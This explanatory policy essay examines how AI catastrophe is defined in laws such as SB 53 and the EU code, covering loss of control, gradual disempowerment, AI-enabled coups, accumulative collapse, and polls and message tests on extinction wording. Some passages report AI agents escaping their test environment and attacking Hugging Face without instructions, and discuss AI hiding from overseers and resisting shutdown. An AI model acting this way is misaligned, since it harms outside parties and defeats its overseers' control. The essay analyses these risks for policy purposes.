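The first problem is that people can take a contained incident as proof of the extreme case. A Los Angeles Times article goes from "loss-of-control incidents" to an AI that might see "wiping out humans as a necessary means to an end" in three sentences. It also mentions Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Readers could easily assume his estimate is about the same thing as the incidents.

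According to the safety report, AI systems would first have to combine many abilities over long periods in the real world, including hiding from their overseers and continuing to operate while people tried to stop them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went undetected by OpenAI for a week, perhaps without trying to hide, and stopped when OpenAI contained them. The incident shows that AI agents can attack outsiders without instructions, but it is little evidence of whether they could survive a determined effort to shut them down.

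The opposite mistake is to treat the extreme case as an ordinary incident. Under the EU code, a company must file a final report within 60 days of resolving a serious incident. This works for a break-in, but nobody could resolve a permanent loss of control or human extinction. Uuk and colleagues warn that people might be unable to detect the worst cases, trace them to their source or recover from them. An official who reads only reports of resolved incidents might conclude that loss of control is manageable.

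Stix and colleagues fear the same result for another reason. They think using the phrase for minor events amounts to "crying wolf", and that people who keep hearing it might dismiss a real warning.

The phrase also implies that someone is in control now. Uuk and colleagues, drawing on work by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, explain why control over AI can never be complete. A system that took every order literally would be dangerous, because people give careless orders. One free enough to work out what people actually want is safer in that respect but harder to predict. Any useful AI agent is therefore partly outside its developer's control from the start, and it may be impossible to tell when the developer has lost the remaining control. Stix and colleagues call this a "creeping problem".

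The same presumption also invites a political objection. Most people have never controlled the AI systems that affect them. Someone who is refused a loan because of a model's score has no say over that model, and that wouldn't change if its developer lost control of it. To her, "loss of control" may sound like a problem for the few companies that had control. The phrase also makes their control look like a safe state that everyone should want to restore, although a dictator with perfectly obedient AI would be in control too.

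### Do grades solve the problem?

Supporters of the phrase can reply that officials only need to add "bounded" or "strict" to it. Nobody would then mistake a break-in for the end of the world, and a government could prepare for each kind separately. It could require companies to report deviations and learn from them, keep emergency plans for bounded cases, and put its main effort into preventing strict ones, since it would get no second chance.

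This is a good answer for people who write laws and emergency plans. Adding a minimum severity would greatly improve the vaguest definitions, such as the one in the senators' bill. But organizations set different thresholds. At Level 5 on the Institute for Security and Technology's scale, corrective measures no longer work and there are "limited containment options", but this need not mean extinction. A Level 5 event could therefore be merely bounded in the Playbook's terms.

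Grades also describe how an event turned out, which officials can't know while it is still happening. On 14 July, the attack on Hugging Face was over but its source was still undiscovered, so nobody could have been certain that it would end as a deviation. Stix and colleagues accept that one grade can turn into another and that small incidents may be "canaries in the coal mine" for large ones. An official who ignored an incident because its grade was still low could miss such a warning.

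Journalists will probably drop the adjectives, just as headline writers are likely to drop the "for him" from Kamala Harris's "existential for him". "Deviation" is also a strangely mild word for 700 agents breaking into a company, and a developer that used it would seem to be making excuses. The grades also don't address the political objection, because all three measure how far AI has escaped human direction, regardless of who was directing it.

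## Which catastrophes do these legal and policy framings miss?

SB 53 and similar laws address single incidents with many casualties or great financial damage, while definitions of loss of control describe an AI system that people can no longer direct or stop. Some researchers worry about catastrophes that fit neither description because hardly anyone dies in them or because the AI does exactly what its owner wants.

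### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humanity could lose its influence over the world without any AI system trying to seize it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company. They give more weight to a less visible reason, that none of these systems can function without people.

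The economy is the simplest case. Customers can buy coffee because they earn wages, and farmers, drivers and baristas supply it because they want wages too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers' share of national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. If AI could do nearly every job more cheaply, companies that kept human staff would lose business to companies that didn't. Most households would then have less to spend, and businesses would have less reason to make what those households want. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, people moved to more complex work, but AI could compete for that work too.

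States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and often to share power with them. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education, and democracy followed within two generations. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate people or share power with them. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote and spread most ideas, a harmful ideology could survive without human followers.

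These changes could also reinforce each other. Voters might demand laws to protect human jobs, but companies that profited from replacing people could spend some of that money on lobbying and persuasion.

In the milder version, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people might live comfortably on welfare payments or shares while losing almost all say over the economy. In the worse version, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many can't afford necessities. In the paper's simple model, wages rise at first and collapse later, so early statistics could be reassuring.

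A law that defines catastrophe by the number of deaths would not apply to the milder version. In the worse version, people could starve, but over many years and with no single incident or company to blame. "Loss of control" fits better, and Chin classifies this scenario as gradual loss of control. But Chin also points out that no single AI agent or defining event causes it. Chin adds that much of the work of preventing it would have to happen after a model's release, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs; a developer can't test for either in a laboratory.

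*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. While their votes still count, voters could interrupt that improvement by electing a government that restricts AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that anyone who resists the pressure to replace people will eventually lose out to those who don't. This argument is strong for rival companies but weaker for countries, because a government can restrict all its companies at once, though it would still have to compete with governments that did not.

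### Coups and lock-in

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone intending it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry instead about an AI-enabled coup, in which people who want power could use AI to take it. Both framings miss this case, where the AI system obeys and the danger comes from the person giving it orders.

Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed help from soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even autocratic governments need some popular support, or at least acquiescence. Obedient AI systems could do much of the soldiers' and officials' work without giving anyone a chance to refuse.

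In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hutchinson (2026) thinks the speed of AI progress also affects the risk of a coup. If AI became superintelligent within days, nobody would have time to plan a coup with it. If progress took many decades, governments could adapt. At a speed in between, some people would have time to realize how useful controlling superintelligence would be, but governments might not have time to stop them.

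A coup is much worse if nobody can ever reverse it. Dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died, and Hutchinson suggests that advanced AI might remove this limit, perhaps by letting a dictator's mind run on a computer. Less exotically, AI systems might keep enforcing a dead ruler's instructions.

Lock-in can also happen without a dictator. Grey and Segerie warn that AI could freeze today's moral and political views before people have had time to improve them. If Europeans had been able to freeze their views in 1700, slavery might still be legal in much of the world.

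Hutchinson isn't sure how seriously to take these concerns. She argues that most attempts to shape the distant future fail, and that new technology has often upset the balance of power and could do so under a dictator too. She also suspects that people who worry about AI may emphasize power concentration partly because outsiders find it more plausible than extinction. William MacAskill replied with results from a small survey he had run that February at the Existential Security Summit. Respondents ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power as the top priority, ahead of misaligned AI that seeks power. Only 16 people answered, so the survey is weak evidence of what specialists generally think.

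### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms wear down a society's ability to recover until a fairly modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Hackers use AI and household devices such as refrigerators to attack power grids, governments watch almost everyone, and convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. A healthy society could probably survive any one of these problems alone. But a city recovering from a blackout needs a working payment system and public announcements that people believe, and in this scenario it might have neither.

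An AI law might apply if a model caused the final shock and enough people died. But no AI law would apply if the shock was a storm that cut off the power, even if years of damage from AI had made the blackout so deadly.

Kasirzadeh gives no threshold at which a society becomes too fragile to recover, which is the theory's weakness. She says setting one is outside the scope of her paper. Without a threshold, nobody can tell a society close to collapse from one that is coping with many problems at once, as most societies do.

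The loss of shared knowledge in her scenario could be a catastrophe by itself. People can't check most facts themselves, so they rely on journalists, official records and friends whose voices they recognize. AI can imitate all of these. People may then believe false evidence, and they may also stop believing true evidence, so that a minister filmed taking a bribe can call the video a fake. This loss might kill nobody directly, but voters who couldn't agree on the facts would find it much harder to notice the other dangers.

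### Suffering without deaths

Definitions that count deaths also leave out suffering. Grey and Segerie describe "s-risks", risks of futures with vastly more suffering than all of history so far. The victims might be artificial minds, if such minds can suffer. A civilization might make trillions of them work in terrible conditions, or create them by accident inside detailed simulations of evolution.

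The suffering of AI systems would not require a loss of control. Their owners could be in full command of them and not know, or not care, that they were suffering. SB 53 counts harm to people and property, and at present the law would treat an AI system as property at most, so its suffering would not count as harm to a person.

Grey and Segerie also mention a much gentler danger, which would probably be hard to legislate against. People could be safe and prosperous, but their lives could lose purpose because AI does everything better than they can.

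### The outcomes against four tests

The table shows whether each outcome above depends on the features that SB 53 and most definitions of loss of control use as criteria. It includes a nerve agent attack and an AI takeover for comparison.

| Outcome | Does it need mass deaths? | A single incident? | A disobedient AI system? | A single responsible developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve agent attack with AI help | Yes, or many serious injuries | Yes | No | Usually |
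| Takeover by an AI system | No | Usually | Yes | Usually |
| Gradual disempowerment | No, though people could eventually starve | No | No | No |
| AI-enabled coup | No | No, it can happen in steps | No | No, though one company may supply the AI |
| Lock-in of a regime or values | No | No | No | No |
| Accumulative collapse | Probably, at the end | Only as the final shock | No | No |
| Loss of shared knowledge | No | No | No | No |
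| Vast suffering of artificial minds | No | No | No | No |

A "no" means only that the outcome can happen without that feature. For example, a coup could begin with a massacre that kills enough people to meet SB 53's threshold, although the act would still require one of its listed causes.

Even the takeover might not involve mass deaths. In his reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill put the chance that humanity would survive past 2100 after losing power to AI at more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. He reasoned that keeping people alive would take a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources, so people would survive if a few AI systems cared even slightly about keeping them alive. Another commenter thought there were compelling arguments that extinction was the most likely result. If MacAskill is right, "extinction" poorly describes even the disaster that people who use the word fear most.

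### A seizure of power with three deaths

Suppose the president of a rich democracy buys a powerful AI system for the civil service, and parliament approves because it will save money. Over three years the system replaces most of the officials who draft regulations, audit taxes and handle police files. It follows orders from the president's office, including improper ones that some of those officials would have refused or told a journalist about.

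The office asks it to check the tax returns of judges, newspaper editors and opposition politicians. It finds real mistakes, as it would in almost anybody's. Prosecutors charge the president's critics and leave her friends alone. Several judges resign, and she appoints replacements by the normal procedure. She then uses an old emergency law to postpone an election, and the new judges rule that she may.

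Crowds gather in the capital. An earlier president would have needed soldiers who were willing to shoot, but this one sends unarmed drones to block the streets and identify everyone there. Three people die in a crush. The unions call a general strike, which achieves little because AI now does most of the work that brings in taxes. The next year the president postpones the election again.

SB 53 would not treat any of this as a catastrophe. Three deaths are far fewer than 50, and nobody used a weapon that the act lists. The AI system did not commit a crime on its own or escape anyone's control. If this had happened in the United States, the president could also argue that her conduct was lawful federal activity, which the act excludes, and judges she had appointed might rule on that argument.

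It isn't a loss of control either, because the president can still correct the system or switch it off. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which has the broadest definition, a system that *refused* to audit her critics could count as out of control, because it would have deviated from its operator's rules.

AI may therefore need to disobey some orders to protect against coups, but people must be able to direct it reliably to protect against loss of control. A developer could try to meet both needs by training a model to refuse only clearly illegal orders. That wouldn't have stopped this president, because auditing a judge's taxes is legal. A model that refused because it suspected her motives would be making political decisions, which many people would also find alarming.

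The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering concentration of power, since its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. But the EU's code of practice does not include concentration of power among the four risks that companies must always assess. If the danger came from a government using a company's AI, the company would also have to tell a regulator that its own customer posed the risk.

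A law designed for this case would mostly regulate the government that buys the system. It could require human officials in jobs where a refusal might matter, or let the opposition inspect the instructions the president's office gives the AI.

### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in 37 countries to estimate the severity of 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

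The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual, and once assuming that they took "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures against the risks.

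The scale counted harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in financial losses. It also covered harm to rights, privacy and democracy, so "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" was catastrophic even if nobody died. A lesser authoritarian takeover was "severe", one level lower. The harm done by the invented president would count as catastrophic only if democracy collapsed worldwide or nobody could ever remove her regime.

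The table gives the average estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

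The 95% confidence interval for power centralization runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, so its estimate is not clearly lower than those for the first two risks. With pragmatic measures in place, the three estimates are almost equal. The estimate for inequality and unemployment, another risk that SB 53 doesn't cover, is also 11% with such measures.

Every expert in the study was also asked to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and power centralization second with 23.5%. Loss of consensus reality, the study's term for the decay of shared knowledge, got 21.6%, the same as dangerous capabilities.

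But the 18% covers more than the chance of a dictatorship, because Saeri and colleagues defined power centralization to include the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. One expert justified a high rating by noting that ten companies make up 38% of the value of the S&P 500 share index. Financial losses alone could also qualify. Another expert complained that a year of unemployment for a million programmers who earned $100,000 each would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole was flourishing. Saeri and colleagues admit that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and that authoritarian lock-in may belong closer to 100 million deaths on the scale than to one million.

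The estimates may be too high for other reasons. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and they rated the fields they worked in. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, although they defined catastrophe more strictly, and one required 800 million deaths. The Delphi study is therefore better evidence of how experts rank the risks than of how likely each risk is.

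It may also underrate slow changes, because the experts could probably picture a cyberattack that crossed a threshold more easily than a gradual shift in society. The researchers asked about AI welfare but left it out of their main charts, because none of the ten kinds of harm on their scale had an AI system as the victim. One expert was more than 99.999% sure there was no risk, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, their suffering might immediately be many times worse than that caused by all factory farming in history.

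### Should laws cover these outcomes?

Supporters of laws like SB 53 can reply that a court needs an event it can examine. Lawyers can prove that an attack injured 51 people, but they would struggle to prove that a country had become 10% less able to govern itself, or to show which company was to blame.

This is a good reason not to fine a developer for gradual disempowerment, but governments can regulate slow harms in other ways. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together do damage. Governments can measure and limit total emissions without proving that a particular factory caused a particular flood. Kulveit and colleagues similarly want researchers to estimate how disempowered people have become. Workers' share of national income would be an obvious first measure, since a large fall would stand out after a century of stability.

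A second reply is that other laws already deal with many of these problems. Saeri and colleagues write that competition policy, labor protections and governance must address the forces behind power centralization and inequality, which safety teams at AI companies can't resolve. This is persuasive if the danger is a monopoly, but much less so if it is the government that enforces the law. The invented president had already replaced the judges who might have stopped her. Gradual disempowerment could weaken enforcement too, because a state that no longer depended on its workers would have less reason to protect them.

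A third reply is that a definition can be too broad to guide anyone. Under the Delphi study's broad definition, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. One expert thought AI-enabled financial scams had already crossed the threshold, at over $20 billion a year, presumably because this adds up to $100 billion over five years. A category that contains both a worldwide dictatorship and ordinary fraud is little help to an official deciding what to do first.

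Broad duties are also easy to evade. A company required by law to guard against harm to society could publish a few vague paragraphs without changing its practices.

These are good reasons to keep SB 53's definition narrow and to deal with coups or unemployment in separate laws that give duties to someone who can fulfill them, but those laws may not exist. The term "catastrophic risk" may also make the list in SB 53 sound complete, leading legislators who voted for the act to believe that the state has dealt with catastrophes from AI.

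### Does "existential risk" fill the gaps?

The term "existential risk" covers more of these outcomes, including a permanent world dictatorship, because it doesn't require deaths. Kulveit and colleagues call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe, even if people remain as well off as they are today. Grey and Segerie treat s-risks as a special class of existential risk.

Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord as saying that he uses "catastrophe" to mean a single decisive event, not a series of events that are bad in combination. Taken strictly, this would exclude gradual disempowerment and accumulative collapse, much as SB 53's single-incident rule does. Ord's shorter definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, has no such restriction, and Kasirzadeh argues for including both decisive and accumulative catastrophes. The term "existential catastrophe" also leaves out disasters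 that end, such as a period in which billions of artificial minds suffered before becoming free.

The term would also be much harder to use in a law. A judge deciding whether the president's second postponed election was an existential catastrophe would need to know whether anyone would remove her regime in the next few centuries, and by the time that was clear, it would be too late to act.

Probabilities of existential catastrophe are also ambiguous. In his reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill gave a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that would stop life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance of an event that would meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilization. The second figure includes changes for the better, so it is not an estimate of existential risk. But someone who asked him how likely AI was to ruin humanity's future could get a very low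 or a fairly high number, depending on whether they meant that civilization would end or that the wrong people or machines would run it.

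## What do surveys and message tests show about the wording?

In October 2025, Americans compared messages about the dangers of AI, and warnings of existential risk came last. Less than a year later, 73% of Americans said in a poll that they were concerned AI could threaten human survival. Both results can be right, because someone can fear extinction and still find a message about jobs more persuasive.

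### The Seismic Foundation's test

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would make people take action on AI, such as signing a petition or contacting a local representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions online. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages, and people picked the most and least compelling.

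Market researchers call this maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Many people give everything a high score on a rating scale. MaxDiff avoids this problem because someone who would give five out of five to warnings about children, jobs and extinction still has to choose the weakest.

The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as "least compelling" from the number of times they picked it as "most compelling", then divide by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared 100 times and was picked as most compelling 40 times and least compelling 15 times would score 0.25. A message with equal numbers of each pick would score zero. In the Seismic test, each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the overall ranking is unlikely to be due to chance.

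| Theme | Overall result | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People over 65 with adult children |
| Children | High, with little difference between the three messages | The same group, and women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | More often picked as least persuasive | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often picked as least persuasive | People aged 35 to 44 |
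| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who put it fourth of six |

Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, according to the body of the paper, and it came fourth among the youngest adults. The abstract's description of it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is therefore too strong.

### Does last place mean that extinction warnings fail?

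MaxDiff scores are relative, so one theme has to come last even if people find all six persuasive. Suppose 60% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 55% after reading about extinction. Extinction could still come last by a wide margin if most people found the jobs message slightly better. The scores would look much the same if nobody would sign after reading about extinction.

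People in the test said which messages they found compelling but didn't sign a petition, and they may be poor judges of what would make them act. Jobs was the winning theme, yet in focus groups Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

With only three messages per theme, one bad message can also lower the average a lot. Without the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", the average for mental health rises to zero. Three other messages about extinction might have done better. In the tests, though, a message's theme mattered more than its style, which makes a complete reversal of the results less likely.

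"Loss of control", the phrase governments have adopted most readily, was not one of the six themes tested. The paper mentions polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. In the Seismic Foundation's own survey of five countries in June 2025, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. When people are simply asked whether they are concerned, loss of control therefore scores about as high as jobs, the theme that won the test.

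Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk, and a third works for the campaign agency Blue State. They seem to have reached their conclusion before the test, since they were collecting sources for the argument in September and present the October results as "experimental validation". But they have no obvious reason to want the extinction wording to lose. They believe in the danger themselves and admit that early warnings of "mortal danger" moved them and their colleagues to act.

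They give three psychological reasons for the result: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of any of these effects for AI. People might also have found extinction implausible.

Better evidence won't help much if people reject extinction warnings because they hate thinking about death, but a real incident could change their minds if they reject them because nothing similar has ever happened. Trippenbach and colleagues use this second explanation, the lack of precedent, to account for why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion. Its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many could remember the Second World War.

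### Tests after the Hugging Face attack

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions to messages about AI. In the first round, in late July 2026, participants heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

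Before the second round in August, the firm replaced the three executives with the story of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about the attack, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the story had "a sizable persuasive effect", and people no longer saw the future dangers as fearmongering.

This suggests that disbelief was at least part of the problem. But the firm also made other changes between the rounds that may have affected the results, such as admitting that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Its summary gives no scores or numbers of participants. The script covered jobs, data centers and harm to children before catastrophe, so the groups never heard a warning of extinction alone.

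Concrete stories worked better than abstract warnings, which supports one half of the Seismic paper's argument. But the concrete story was about AI agents escaping their developer's control, and it made people take catastrophic risk more seriously, which qualifies the other half. The Seismic test ran nine months before the attack, so none of its messages could have mentioned the attack.

The July groups also supported six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, so the choice between "extinction" and "jobs" may have had little effect on which laws they wanted.

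A smaller study by Wilson, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, contradicts the Seismic paper more directly. Participants read a three-minute article about superintelligence, based on Ajeya Cotra's analogy of a child who has to hire adults to run a company. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation.

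Wilson's result shows that some people respond to an argument about superintelligence when they spend three minutes on it, but petition signers often spend less. People who have just read an article may also feel they ought to report a change of mind. The figures don't show whether an article about jobs would have changed more minds.

### How many Americans fear extinction?

Polls that ask directly about extinction produce very different numbers. The lowest is from a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The highest is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

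Politico commissioned a poll that gave people a scale of risk, and 63% chose one of the top three answers, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* asked whether AI would eventually take control of humans. YouGov asked whether "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI. The highest figure is from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which asked about losing control of AI.

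| Pollster | Date (2026) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 29 May–3 June | Is human extinction because of AI likely? | 27% likely |
| YouGov | Not stated | Are you concerned that a technology will end the human race? | 41% very or somewhat |
| Fox News | 28 February–2 March | Are you concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans? | 52% extremely or very |
| Politico | 13–15 September | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
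| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Are you concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June | Is the risk of losing control of AI serious, and should Congress ensure that someone addresses it? | 84% agree |

The table paraphrases the questions, but the differences between them explain much of the spread in the results. Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone should tell *The Argument* that extinction is not likely. The same person would probably tell Quinnipiac they were very concerned, as most people would be about a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. The words "could potentially" make agreeing even easier, since hardly anyone can rule out a potential threat.

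Some of the difference between 27% and 63% could also be a real rise in fear. On 8 September, Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI might kill off humanity within the next decade, a story that Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) said "shook the world". Politico's poll began five days later. Politico and Quinnipiac didn't repeat the question from *The Argument*, so their polls can't show how much of the difference is due to such a rise.

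Headline writers also choose how to present poll results. The 63% in Common Dreams' headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* includes everyone who saw at least a moderate risk. An equally accurate headline could have used 37%, by leaving out people who saw only a moderate risk, or 17%, by referring to "almost certain" destruction.

The 84% deserves the least weight because the AI Policy Institute asked people to agree or disagree with a statement that made two claims, that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should ensure someone deals with it. A voter who doubted the first claim but saw no harm in the second could not answer them separately. People also tend to agree with statements that sound sensible.

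Other pollsters put a condition or an example into the question. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity *if* companies developed it without proper safeguards. Someone who expected good safeguards could agree without being worried. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey* (2025) found that 63% of adults thought AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, "for instance" to develop weapons of mass destruction or to blackmail users, a figure that would include people who had only blackmail in mind.

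### Does the best word depend on the party?

Republicans and Democrats may react to different words. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. In the latest poll, concern had risen to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. But when Fox News asked about AI taking control of humans, the most worried groups included very conservative voters (63%) and Republicans (58%), compared with 52% of all voters.

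The two polls don't provide enough evidence to conclude that conservatives fear losing control and liberals fear extinction, because their samples, dates and answer scales differed. On the AI Policy Institute's question about loss of control, Democrats were slightly more likely to agree than Republicans, by 87% to 82%.

The evidence that "security" appeals especially to conservatives is more consistent. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported national security testing of the most capable models, while 72% of each party supported mandatory safety testing. In the Seismic test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest people. Conservatives in the Engagious groups were more worried than liberals about China getting advanced chips. Lutnick's new name for the American institute suits these voters, though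 nobody has shown that he chose it for that reason.

### The alternative can matter more than the danger

Support for a ban on more powerful AI also depends on the alternative a pollster offers. In June, the AI Policy Institute gave the same 1,007 likely voters two choices. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, but only 21% preferred the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

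That is a difference of 42 points, even though the survey described the ban in the same way. The standards also sounded attractive because they were meant to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. The institute interprets the 63% more as opposition to having no rules than as support for a ban, which seems right.

The September polls show a similar pattern. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing development and continuing it, 48% chose a pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% preferred to slow down and 30% wanted to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Campaigners and industry lobbyists could each cite one of these polls as evidence of public support.

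### Concern, salience and action

Even an accurate measure of fear is a poor guide to what people will do about it. Opinion researchers distinguish concern, which is how much an issue worries people when a pollster raises it, from salience, which is how important they think it is compared with other issues. Both are different from willingness to act, which is itself different from acting.

A nurse might tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned about human survival, but name housing and healthcare when another pollster asks for the country's two biggest problems. She might also say she would sign a petition about AI, then delete one that arrives by email while she is on her way to work. Her answers would all be honest, but a campaigner who had seen only the first would expect far too much of her.

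The poll for *The Argument* covered both belief that extinction was likely and concern about AI as a political issue in the same group of voters. While 27% thought extinction was likely, 25% thought so but did not name AI as one of their top two issues, which leaves only about 2% who did both. Since 6% named AI, about two-thirds of those who did seem to have had some other reason, perhaps jobs or data centers, although rounding makes this estimate rough.

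Jain's title claims these voters "don't care", which goes too far. A voter can care a great deal about her third priority. She might also think her vote wouldn't affect whether AI kills everyone but would affect her taxes.

These figures matter for the 2026 midterm elections because candidates tend to respond to what voters rank highly. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that doesn't show that any of them would change their own vote. Jain said it was too soon to know the political effects and that anyone who claimed to know them was "lying, honestly". He compared AI to abortion, where polls had not shown how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it.

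Broad unease about AI had not grown by early summer either. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in late June that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in 2023. That share had risen from 38% in 2022 and then stayed nearly flat through three years of extinction warnings. But Pew asked about daily life, so someone could become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

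When pollsters ask about one worry at a time, different worries can get almost identical levels of agreement. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) reports that in June, 72% of adults agreed that AI would lead to fewer jobs and 72% agreed that it threatened human connection. Quinnipiac's figure for human survival was 73%. MaxDiff is useful because it makes people choose between such worries, and the Seismic result probably shows that extinction had low salience in October 2025.

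Clearer Thinking studied 403 people that same month and found that they were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives. About as many had low concern for themselves (36%) as high concern (35%). A threat to everyone may not feel like a threat to oneself, which fits the Seismic researchers' idea that people need a personal connection.

The closest the Seismic paper comes to evidence of behavior is its data on Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement, but stayed very low compared with searches for "AI suicide". Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had used a chatbot. The paper rightly warns that searches are volatile and don't predict lasting activism. Search data also leave out people who read about extinction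 on a news site and so have no need to search for it.

### Wording effects among AI researchers

Experts react to wording too. The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. Its 2023 survey included 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. Some questions asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and different researchers received different versions of these questions.

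| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

In a fourth version, researchers divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. The median for the extremely bad outcome was again 5%.

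The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. If five researchers answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.2%, the same as in the first row. A speaker can therefore report the survey accurately and still make it sound more alarming by quoting the mean or less alarming by quoting the median.

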